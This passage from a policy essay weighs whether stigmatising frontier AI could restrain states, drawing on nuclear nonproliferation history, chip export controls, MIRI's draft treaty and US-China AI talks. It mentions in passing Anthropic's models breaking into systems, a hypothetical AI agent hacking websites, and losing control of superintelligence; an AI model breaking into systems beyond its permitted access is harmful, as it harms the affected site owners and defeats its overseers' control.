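Shampa Biswas, a scholar of international relations, told Jadaliyya that her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014) covers India's use of the apartheid argument "in its quest for nuclear weapons status". She thinks the hierarchy is real. Powerful countries, nearly all of them nuclear-armed, used sanctions to make Iran give up any nuclear ambitions, while they had no intention of giving up their own weapons and said little about Israel's. But she also opposes an Iranian bomb, which she thinks would hurt Iranians more than it would endanger world peace. She also points to the uranium miners and the communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests. They gain nothing when their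 own government gets nuclear weapons, so a government can describe a real injustice and use it to justify a project that makes its people worse off.

The charge is also easy for others to adopt. Three months before India's tests, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* accused Washington of "a form of 'nuclear apartheid'" over its sanctions against Pakistan.

### Why most countries accept an unequal treaty

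Each new nuclear-armed state adds some risk of an accident, a theft or a misjudged crisis, even if it's as careful as the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 1% chance of a disaster in a given decade. Five such states then have about a 5% chance of at least one disaster, and ten have nearly a 10% chance. One can make this argument against proliferation without believing that Indians are less responsible than Americans. But it also counts against the arsenals of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so it sounds hypocritical from a government that is modernising its own weapons.

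*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) observes that public debate in most countries assumes proliferation is dangerous. Scholars are more divided. The optimists think nuclear weapons make governments too frightened to start major wars, so a gradual spread might even help prevent them, but few non-nuclear governments seem willing to rely on this.

The NPT's membership is the best evidence that most states without nuclear weapons prefer it to no treaty. An article published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, calls nonproliferation a goal "to which few object" and notes that its supporters like to cite the treaty's record number of signatories. Singh called the 1995 extension "forced", and governments do sometimes sign treaties under pressure. But Thomas Graham, who led the American effort to secure the extension, and his co-author connect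 it with the view that new nuclear-weapon states would be detrimental to international security (Graham and Shaw 1998).

Even unequal rules can make the weaker party better off. Argentina and Brazil had both worked on nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb, and in the 1990s both joined the NPT. Neither got the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers, but each gained some assurance that the other wouldn't build one. India couldn't get the same benefit, because the treaty would have bound India and Pakistan while leaving China its weapons.

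People may reject a deal that would help them if they find it insulting. In a well-known experiment, one person proposes how to divide some money and another can only accept or refuse. People often refuse a small share, even though refusing leaves both with nothing. Any stigma that a few powerful countries promote runs this risk, because a government can win support at home by rejecting it. The political scientist Priya Chacko writes that talk of nonproliferation has "enjoyed little legitimacy in India", even though India usually endorsed the aim of disarmament.

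### Complaints about unequal access to AI

The closest equivalent in AI concerns America's export controls on advanced chips. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, is subtitled "How America's AI Chip Export Controls Are Constructing a New Legal Hierarchy". Its reasoning is that a country without powerful chips can't train competitive models. Congress is considering tighter controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, and that a separate bill to stop companies diverting chips to China was also moving through Congress.

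These controls resemble the NPT's division more closely than a ban on superintelligence would. They are meant to slow China's progress, but American companies can keep training larger models. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that controls aimed at China could also make it harder for America's developing-country partners to build their own systems, and could push them towards China. It says that countries unable to adapt or build models risk "a new cycle of digital colonialism", though it applies that phrase to dependence in general, not to the controls.

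A government that has to choose between Chinese help and American restrictions may well suspect that American warnings about dangerous AI are a pretext for holding it back, which gives China an opportunity. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Global South means roughly the world's developing countries. The United States emphasised export controls and put few resources into spreading its own technology.

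Other complaints are less about restrictions. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance* mentions the chip controls but is mainly about who owns data centres and cloud services. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) warns that differences in energy, data centres and supply chains "could harden into structural inequality".

Government ministers have mostly asked for a share in AI. Kwame McCoy, a minister from Guyana, said in April 2025 that AI should be "not a privilege of the few but a platform of opportunity for all" and wanted leading countries to share their expertise, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana calls for inclusive global AI governance at Hong Kong forum* (2025). Turkey's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacir, called AI a "lever of power" in international relations and blamed "a small number of global tech giants",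 according to TRT World's *Turkish minister warns of AI ‘domination’ as economists decry ‘techno-feudalism’*. He did not object to limits on frontier models.

At their September 2026 summit in New Delhi, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for both wider access to AI resources and stronger safeguards. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed an international body to evaluate AI independently. ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*, an opinion piece on the summit, says that AI risks "locking the Global South into the role of data providers and end-users".

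None of these statements is an objection to a stigma on superintelligence. McCoy's examples were public services, health care and farming, which a narrow stigma would mostly not affect. But he had no reason to comment on a ban, since nobody had tried to impose one on Guyana, and his view might change if inspectors wanted to see Guyana's data centres.

The language of colonialism can also support a stigma. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) uses the term "AI colonialism" to describe an industry whose profits go to rich countries while workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines label data for as little as $1.50 an hour. Someone who sees AI this way might welcome a campaign to make the largest models disreputable. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence would be just as unfair, because a country with no AI companies would get little of the profit but could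 suffer the full harm.

### The same limit for everyone

Unlike the NPT, MIRI's draft treaty doesn't divide countries into two classes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop everyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. American companies would have to stop too, and MIRI admits that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". MIRI wants the limit because it thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, which is different from the claim Gusterson objected to, that some peoples aren't fit to hold a dangerous weapon.

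Amodei's argument against a halt, that authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, is more vulnerable to Gusterson's objection. There may be good reasons to fear a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one. But a norm based on those reasons depends on a judgment about who may be trusted with power, and many people in other countries will disagree with that judgment.

A rule can treat everyone alike and still leave the leaders ahead, depending on what it lets them keep.

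| Rule | What it forbids | What the leaders keep |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Their arsenals, while they negotiate on disarmament |
| Nuclear test ban of 1996 | Test explosions, for everyone | Their arsenals and the knowledge from earlier tests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons, for everyone | No chemical weapons |
| American chip controls | Sales of advanced chips to some countries | The chips, and the freedom to train larger models |
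| MIRI's draft | Training above the limit, for everyone | Existing models and chips, and control of the governing council |

The test ban is the most useful comparison for MIRI's draft. It made no exceptions, yet Singh objected to it almost as strongly as to the NPT. He said it ratified "the nuclear status quo", because other countries had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. He also considered it coercive that the treaty couldn't take effect until India and 43 other countries had joined. An equal rule didn't satisfy India while its rivals kept what they had gained from the kind of tests they now wanted to ban.

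### What latecomers would lose

A freeze on training would put a country like South Korea in a similar position. Two models already in circulation, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computation as the limit would allow. Even if the 10,000 chips that Korea plans to buy were Nvidia's older H100s, each doing roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, they would reach the limit in about three days. Korea could still run models on its chips, but it couldn't train the kind of model it had bought them for.

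American and Chinese companies would lose more in absolute terms than latecomers, since they would have to abandon their next models and much of the value of their investments. But they could keep selling access to their existing models, while a latecomer would have to rent or download a model it wasn't allowed to build. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are free to download, but neither would give a latecomer the prestige of having its own model.

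The gap might narrow with time. MIRI expects training methods to improve before its treaty takes effect, so a model trained at the limit would be more capable than one trained with the same computation today. But the United States and China would have the most influence over whether the limit stayed the same, because they would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Others with enough power or influence over AI could join them, but MIRI wants to keep the number small so that the rules are easy to change. The coalition could sanction reluctant countries and disrupt another country's attempt to build superintelligence. A Brazilian or Nigerian official might accept the limit on training and still object to this arrangement.

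Leaders could compensate latecomers with access to chips and models, as the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states did with nuclear energy. But the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Chips that run a medical model can also help train a dangerous one, so MIRI would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored buildings. At the speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. More generous compensation would require more inspection, which latecomers may also resent.

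Equal rules would therefore remove the complaint that one country may build what another may not, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of starting first. After its tests had shown that it could make a range of nuclear weapons, India announced a voluntary halt to testing and, according to Singh, accepted the substance of the ban. A government that expects a freeze on frontier AI has the same incentive to catch up before the freeze begins. It would have a better excuse if American companies were still training larger models while the US government condemned other countries' models.

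## When do condemned states embrace the forbidden technology?

India responded to the rules against its nuclear weapons by conducting five more tests. South Africa, which other governments had condemned far more harshly than India because of apartheid, built six nuclear bombs and then destroyed them. A stigma on frontier AI might likewise discourage some governments from building it and make others more eager to.

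### Three responses to stigma

Adler-Nissen describes three ways a state can respond to stigma. It can accept the judgement and work to regain good standing, accept the standard but deny having broken it, or reject the standard and treat the stigma as a source of pride. She calls the third response counter-stigmatisation.

West Germany accepted the judgement. It sought the approval of its former enemies, joined NATO in 1955, and from the 1980s discussed the Nazi past much more openly.

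In February 2000 the other 14 members of the European Union cut political contacts with Austria's government because Jörg Haider's far-right party had joined it. Austrian leaders rejected the criticism, insisting that they shared Europe's democratic values, and smaller countries such as Denmark increasingly sympathised. The 14 governments lifted the sanctions that September, after a committee they had appointed reported that the sanctions had strengthened Haider's party.

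Cuba turned its stigma into a source of pride. The United States spent decades trying to isolate it, but Cuban leaders won admiration in Latin America for standing up to Washington. Canada, Mexico and the European Union made it illegal for their citizens to comply with the American embargo. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3, and Adler-Nissen concludes that the United States had made itself the offender. She also notes that a government can succeed in this way while its people face shortages.

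She chose the three countries because they roughly fit the three responses, so they can't show how common each response is. She also relied on public documents and didn't try to work out what leaders privately felt.

Countries that have long felt looked down on may react most strongly to condemnation. *States as outsiders* (Zarakol, 2010) argues that states outside the Western core have carried a stigma that drives much of their policy, especially after a major defeat. Zarakol expects them to prefer strategies that satisfy their craving for status. Turkey and Japan sought status by copying the West, but a government that expects the West never to accept it may get more status from defiance.

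### Rewards at home

Condemnation often backfires because it tends to come from a state's rivals. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who studies human rights, explains in Public Seminar that governments criticise rivals more readily than friends because they have less to lose. But a state has little reason to please its rivals and can dismiss their criticism as an attack. Allies are more believable but more reluctant to speak.

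Her example is Uganda's 2009 bill against homosexuality, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and politicians championed it to win their support. President Museveni seems to have wanted something milder but had little room to push for it. The bill became law, and a court annulled it on a technicality in 2014, but Uganda passed a similar law in 2023.

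Leaders can also invite condemnation on purpose. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman says Vladimir Putin probably did this with Russia's law against "gay propaganda". She adds that a country that keeps defying a norm can make defiance part of its identity. In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) expects shaming to provoke anger and resistance especially when cultural outsiders seem to condemn local customs.

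A harsh law costs its supporters very little, though, while a nuclear arsenal or a frontier AI programme costs billions. Public approval for defying foreigners is therefore rarely enough to make a leader start one, but it may be enough to stop a leader from cancelling one.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans studied leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India, and found that the ones with definite nuclear ambitions were "oppositional nationalists". They saw their nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Fear of the enemy and pride in their nation's standing together made the bomb feel like an absolute necessity. Other leaders find the choice much harder and mostly hold back.

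Hymans therefore doubts that the NPT restrained many countries. Even before the mid-1970s, when the treaty and its inspections started to matter, far more states could build a bomb than had built one. If he's right, most leaders don't want nuclear weapons anyway, and condemning the weapons won't stop the few who do. But his theory doesn't settle whether identity or security matters more, because fear of an enemy is part of the identity he describes, and some leaders have good reason to be afraid.

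### North Korea's constitution

North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. It has since written nuclear weapons into its laws step by step:

- In 2012 the preamble to its constitution began to describe it as a nuclear-armed state.
- In 2022 a law set out five conditions for using the weapons, some of which seem to allow striking first, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Pyongyang’s nuclear turn exposes limits of Seoul’s strategy* (2026).
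- In September 2023 parliament unanimously amended Article 58 to commit the country to developing them further, as KBS World's *Corea del Norte refuerza su política nuclear en la Constitución* reports.
- In March 2026 a revised constitution gave Kim Jong Un direct command of the nuclear forces and let him delegate the authority to launch a counterstrike.

Kim's speeches combine pride with fear, much as Hymans would predict. In 2023 he said the nuclear programme "enhances the national prestige and might", according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2023). In the same speech he said North Korea would have suffered a nuclear holocaust long ago if it had relied on another country's nuclear protection. In March 2026 he told parliament that only the strongest power could guarantee the nation's dignity, and promised to consolidate its "absolutely irreversible" nuclear status (Michigan Public,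 *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status*, 2026).

The details of the 2026 constitution have more to do with security. ISW's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that the clause on delegation is meant to deter South Korea or the United States from trying to kill the leadership in a crisis. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the clause probably just publicises existing plans.

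North Korea doesn't entirely reject the world's standards either. DW reports that its constitution now calls it a "responsible nuclear weapons state". The word "responsible" suggests that it wants other governments to accept it. Analysts cited by Michigan Public think Kim's long-term aim is relief from sanctions and tacit recognition as a nuclear power.

Fear is probably the main reason North Korea has the bomb, and pride makes it harder to give up. The government agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994, even though it was already proud of it, so pride didn't always prevent concessions. But Kim now wants to tie the weapons to the country's existence as a sovereign nation, and ISW expects further pressure to fail.

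### Iran's right to enrich

Iran's government says it doesn't want nuclear weapons, but it claims a right to enrich uranium, which can fuel power stations at low enrichment levels and bombs at high ones. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment. Because Iran appeals to the treaty its critics accuse it of breaking, its response is closer to Austria's than to North Korea's.

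Iran is also proud of the technology. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman said in November 2026 that the right to enrich was "not something Germany, France or others have granted us" (The Times of Israel's *Iran rejects demand to halt uranium enrichment, criticizes IAEA for ‘nontechnical speculation’*). Iran doesn't need to enrich uranium for electricity, because its only nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel. Before the war it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the level power stations use. It evidently wanted a symbol of independence or the option of a bomb, perhaps both.

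Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program when it could keep some uranium enrichment. Under a 2015 agreement, it capped enrichment at 3.67% and let inspectors in, and other governments lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but not let anyone inspect. A second war began in February 2026, and its opening strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. In September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, voted to report Iran to the UN Security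 Council, over Chinese and Russian objections (Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The same day Iran, China and Russia jointly said that inspections could resume only after an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against new attacks. *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) adds that Iran's envoy objected that his country had been bombed and was then asked, in a condescending tone, for details of its nuclear material.

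The bombing gave Iran a stronger reason to want a nuclear weapon than any insult could. Members of parliament have debated leaving the NPT and changing the country's nuclear doctrine (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said the doctrine hadn't changed "for now", and that Iran wanted a "good, honorable and dignified agreement" (JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*).

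Such an agreement might let Iran enrich uranium to a low level. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Saudi report that Washington had accepted enrichment up to 3.67%, the old limit. Iran denied that the two sides were discussing enrichment at all, according to Report.az's *Baghaei* (2026). If the offer was real, Iran could accept it without conceding that it never had the right to enrich.

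### Libya and South Africa

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to this after decades of defying the West, so pride alone doesn't make a government keep a weapons programme. He gave up less than it seemed, because Libya had bought equipment and a bomb design on the black market but was a long way from building a weapon. Sanctions had also hurt Libya's oil industry, and in return for giving up the programmes it got trade and, in 2006, full diplomatic relations with the United States.

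In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened because Gaddafi was crushing an uprising, and an unfinished nuclear programme might not have saved him. But other governments learned from the case that a government can regain good standing and still be overthrown.

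South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. The threat it faced had receded by then, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Sagan's explanation is that the white government feared leaving the bombs to its successors, which also has more to do with security than shame. Stigma mattered mostly because apartheid had isolated the country. President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end that isolation, and a secret arsenal would have made that harder.

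Libya and South Africa both kept their programmes secret, so neither government had taught its people to be proud of them. De Klerk told the public about South Africa's bombs only in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. North Korea and Iran celebrated their programmes in public, which makes it harder for them to back down. Governments that now boast about national AI models may find them hard to abandon for the same reason.

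### India's exemption

India regained much of its respectability without disarming or joining the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, had formed in response to India's 1974 test. In September 2008, under strong American pressure, it exempted India from its usual rules, so members could sell India reactors and fuel. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

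Security probably explains both sides of this bargain better than identity does. India wanted a deterrent against China and Pakistan, and the United States wanted India as a partner against China. Pride still limited the terms, since no Indian government could easily have accepted a deal that described its bombs as illegitimate. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it.

The exemption rewarded a country that had held out for 34 years and become useful to its most powerful critic. North Korea may hope for the same, although it has much less to offer.

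### What makes condemnation backfire

| Country | Main critics | Way back | Outside support | Public pride in the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The United States and its allies | Offered, but its leaders distrust it | China and Russia | Strong, at least officially | Kept its weapons |
| Iran | The United States, Israel and Europe | The 2015 agreement, until 2018 | China and Russia, mainly diplomatic | Strong for enrichment | No known weapon, still claims a right to enrich |
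| Libya | The United States and Britain | Yes | Little | Little, since it was secret | Gave up its programme |
| South Africa | Most of the world | Yes, with the end of apartheid | Almost none | None, since it was secret | Destroyed its weapons |
| India | The United States and other suppliers | Yes, without disarming | The Soviet Union, later the United States | Strong | Kept its weapons and regained trade |

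Five cases can't prove much, and Libya and South Africa also had weaker security reasons to continue. But the pattern fits the theories, in that countries gave in when they had a way to regain good standing, few allies, and no public that took pride in the program.

Outside support makes disgrace easier for a state to bear. The Dong-A Ilbo's editorial connects North Korea's open rejection of sanctions with its ties to Russia and China. *When Stigmatization Fails*, an article about Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, finds that Western governments couldn't keep together a committed group of accusers or impose severe enough penalties. It attributes this partly to Russia's counter-stigmatisation. Mild penalties may be worse than none if they give a leader something to defy without making defiance painful.

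The earlier model of a government's choice (material gain m, weight on reputation w, reward p, penalty k, condemning share q) can include this. Let d be the reward at home for each unit of condemnation. The government then builds if

m + w[p(1 − q) − kq + dq] > 0

which is the same as

m + w[p + (d − p − k)q] > 0

More condemnation therefore encourages building only if d is greater than p + k, because the applause at home must make up for both the lost admiration and the penalty. With the earlier invented values of p = 4 and k = 6, d has to exceed 10.

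Let w = 1, and take a government that wants only prestige (m = 0).

- With d = 5, it holds out until 80% of its audience condemns building, up from 40% without the reward.
- With d = 8, it never stops, although condemnation still makes building less attractive.
- With d = 12, condemnation makes building more attractive. A government with m = −5, which wouldn't build even if everyone admired it for doing so, starts once more than half its audience condemns it.

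Stigma can thus fail long before it backfires. It is more likely to backfire when a government has outside support or no way back to good standing. If a friendly power's help cuts k from 6 to 3, d only has to exceed 7. If other countries will punish the government whether or not it builds, the penalty no longer affects its choice, and d only has to exceed 4.

### Proud to keep going

President Trump, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen already treat refusing to slow AI as a virtue, but none of them is a pariah. No government has cut ties with the United States over its frontier models, and investors still want shares in the companies that build them. Much of the three men's audience still grants them the prestige they claim, whereas Cuba and North Korea had already lost their standing and had to make a virtue of the loss.

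Anthropic gained customers by defying the Pentagon, and a campaign against frontier AI could similarly help those who defy it. Terman compares a state condemned by a rival to a Trump supporter who is thrown out of a restaurant for wearing a MAGA hat and can then boast about it to his friends. An American politician might likewise boast of being denounced by European governments or the other party. South Korea's president would gain less from defying an American complaint about his country's models, because most Koreans want the alliance with the United States and the country's new programme depends on Nvidia's chips.

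## Would the norm bind only some states?

A government can escape a stigma by doing the condemned work in secret, or by controlling the press and elections through which its own people might object. Shame works best on governments that answer to voters, and on companies whose staff, customers and investors can leave. A successful campaign against frontier AI might therefore slow the most cautious developers and let the least cautious take the lead.

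A norm that bound only some states could be worse than no campaign at all. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides what happens to everybody. Even MIRI, which wants a halt, says in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt must cover every country, because others would carry on if only cautious developers stopped. Five European countries have already left the landmine treaty rather than stay bound by a rule that Russia never accepted.

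### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. But the convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

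Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but secretly developed biological weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He and his colleagues could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

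Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it closed. The United States says Russia still has one, which Russia denies.

The stigma led Soviet leaders to hide their programme, so they gained no prestige from it and couldn't use it to deter anyone. But they kept it going for nearly twenty years while publicly supporting the ban, as critics fear states would do under a stigma on frontier AI. Some of the people involved also thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed one of the Soviet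 reasons for cheating, though probably not the only one.

The United States lost little by keeping its promise to give up biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons. Restraint on superintelligence could leave a state much worse off if a cheater gained a decisive advantage or lost control of what it had built. But a frontier project would be harder to disguise than a germ laboratory. Biopreparat could pass off its fermenters as equipment for making vaccines, whereas a large data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention.

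### Is China racing?

People who make this objection usually have China in mind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest that it is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in fewer rules.

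Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, since the Soviet Union appeared to support the biological weapons ban in 1975 while secretly running a weapons programme. Chinese companies clearly want to compete at the frontier, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The narrower gap shows that China can follow closely, but not that its government wants to be first.

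China's chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of how urgently its government wants to win. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. A government desperate to win soon would probably want as many H200s as it could get, but one that expected a long contest, or feared that Washington would cut off its supply, might prefer to wait for Chinese chips.

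China's leaders also sound more favourable to shared limits than America's do. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi's position suits a country that is behind, because open sharing helps it catch up and common rules would slow the leader. But other governments can also hold China to what Xi said.

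The leader who now most openly rejects restraint is an elected one, which counts against the objection's assumption that democracies feel shame and dictatorships don't. China has also responded to disgrace before, when it imprisoned He Jiankui after scientists condemned him for creating gene-edited babies. Giving up a frontier model would be a large sacrifice for the government, though, while imprisoning him was a very small one.

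On this evidence, China seems to be a fast follower that would like to lead but isn't taking extreme risks to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if China came to believe American claims about a race.

### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September, and the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments have reason to fear these risks regardless of which country leads in AI.

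Infocom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the planned US-China AI incident channel and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A stigma could make this harder, because governments and companies are slower to report an accident if it will disgrace them.

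The dialogue had begun by mid-November, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks*. Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. On 16 November the United States also announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

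Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its official account, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

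None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The one on military decisions is a norm about how AI is used, like the norm against killer robots. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. But even these modest talks could build some of the trust a stricter agreement would need.

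The summit also made superintelligence harder to stigmatize. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence. Campaigners chose superintelligence as a target because the word meant something nobody had built. If it comes to mean AI in general, a proposal to ban it will sound like a proposal to ban office software. Trump already uses the word to boast, calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence".

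### Who has the chips

Campaigners can reply that they don't need to shame every government, because few countries could build a superintelligence soon. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all of the best chips. The United States and China dominate AI development, and he thinks each could plausibly bring its allies into an agreement.

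This is a good answer to worries about small rogue states, but it doesn't help if the United States holds back and China doesn't. MIRI expects that even if both stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt elsewhere.

The advantage also won't last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose training a model takes 10,000 chips today. Reaching the same capability would take about 370 chips after three years at the slowest rate, or about three chips after two years at the fastest.

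### Slowing down alone

Restraint by one country can still lower the risk if that country is in the lead and others follow it. South Korea, for example, aims to nearly match the best models, and that target would rise more slowly if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers also learn from American research.

How much this helps depends on the size of the lead. MIRI estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Two or three of the 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law could use up that lead. The lead might last longer if Chinese companies had less American work to copy.

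People draw opposite conclusions from such a short lead. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to get a healthy lead, then give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China wouldn't start a war to prevent that lead, and that an American government would choose to give up part of it for safety. The Trump administration has shown little sign that it would.

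Slowing down unilaterally can therefore gain months for safety work, but it can't sustain a halt for years. Sharing the results of that work may do more good. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method of controlling one. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A company admired for publishing its safety methods could likewise make even a competitor indifferent to stigma safer, as long as the methods didn't slow the competitor down much.

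### What inspection adds to shame

If nobody can detect secret work, condemnation falls mainly on developers who are open about what they do, which can encourage developers to hide things. Anthropic got bad publicity for disclosing its models' break-ins. A company that had kept a similar incident quiet would have avoided that publicity.

The earlier model of a government's choice can show how much detection matters. Suppose that the whole audience condemns building, and that reputation has a weight of 1. A government that builds in secret gets no prestige, and it pays the penalty k only if others discover the project, which happens with probability s. It builds if

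m − sk > 0

With the invented value k = 6, a government with a material gain of m = 3 won't build openly, but it will build in secret if it thinks the chance of discovery is below one half. Better detection could stop this government even if nobody disapproved more strongly. It wouldn't stop the government with m = 10, which builds even when discovery is certain.

Barnett starts from the monitored data centres in MIRI's draft treaty. Governments would also track newly made chips and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. He cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep mistrust. Military data centres would be a particular problem, because governments might not let a rival's inspectors in.

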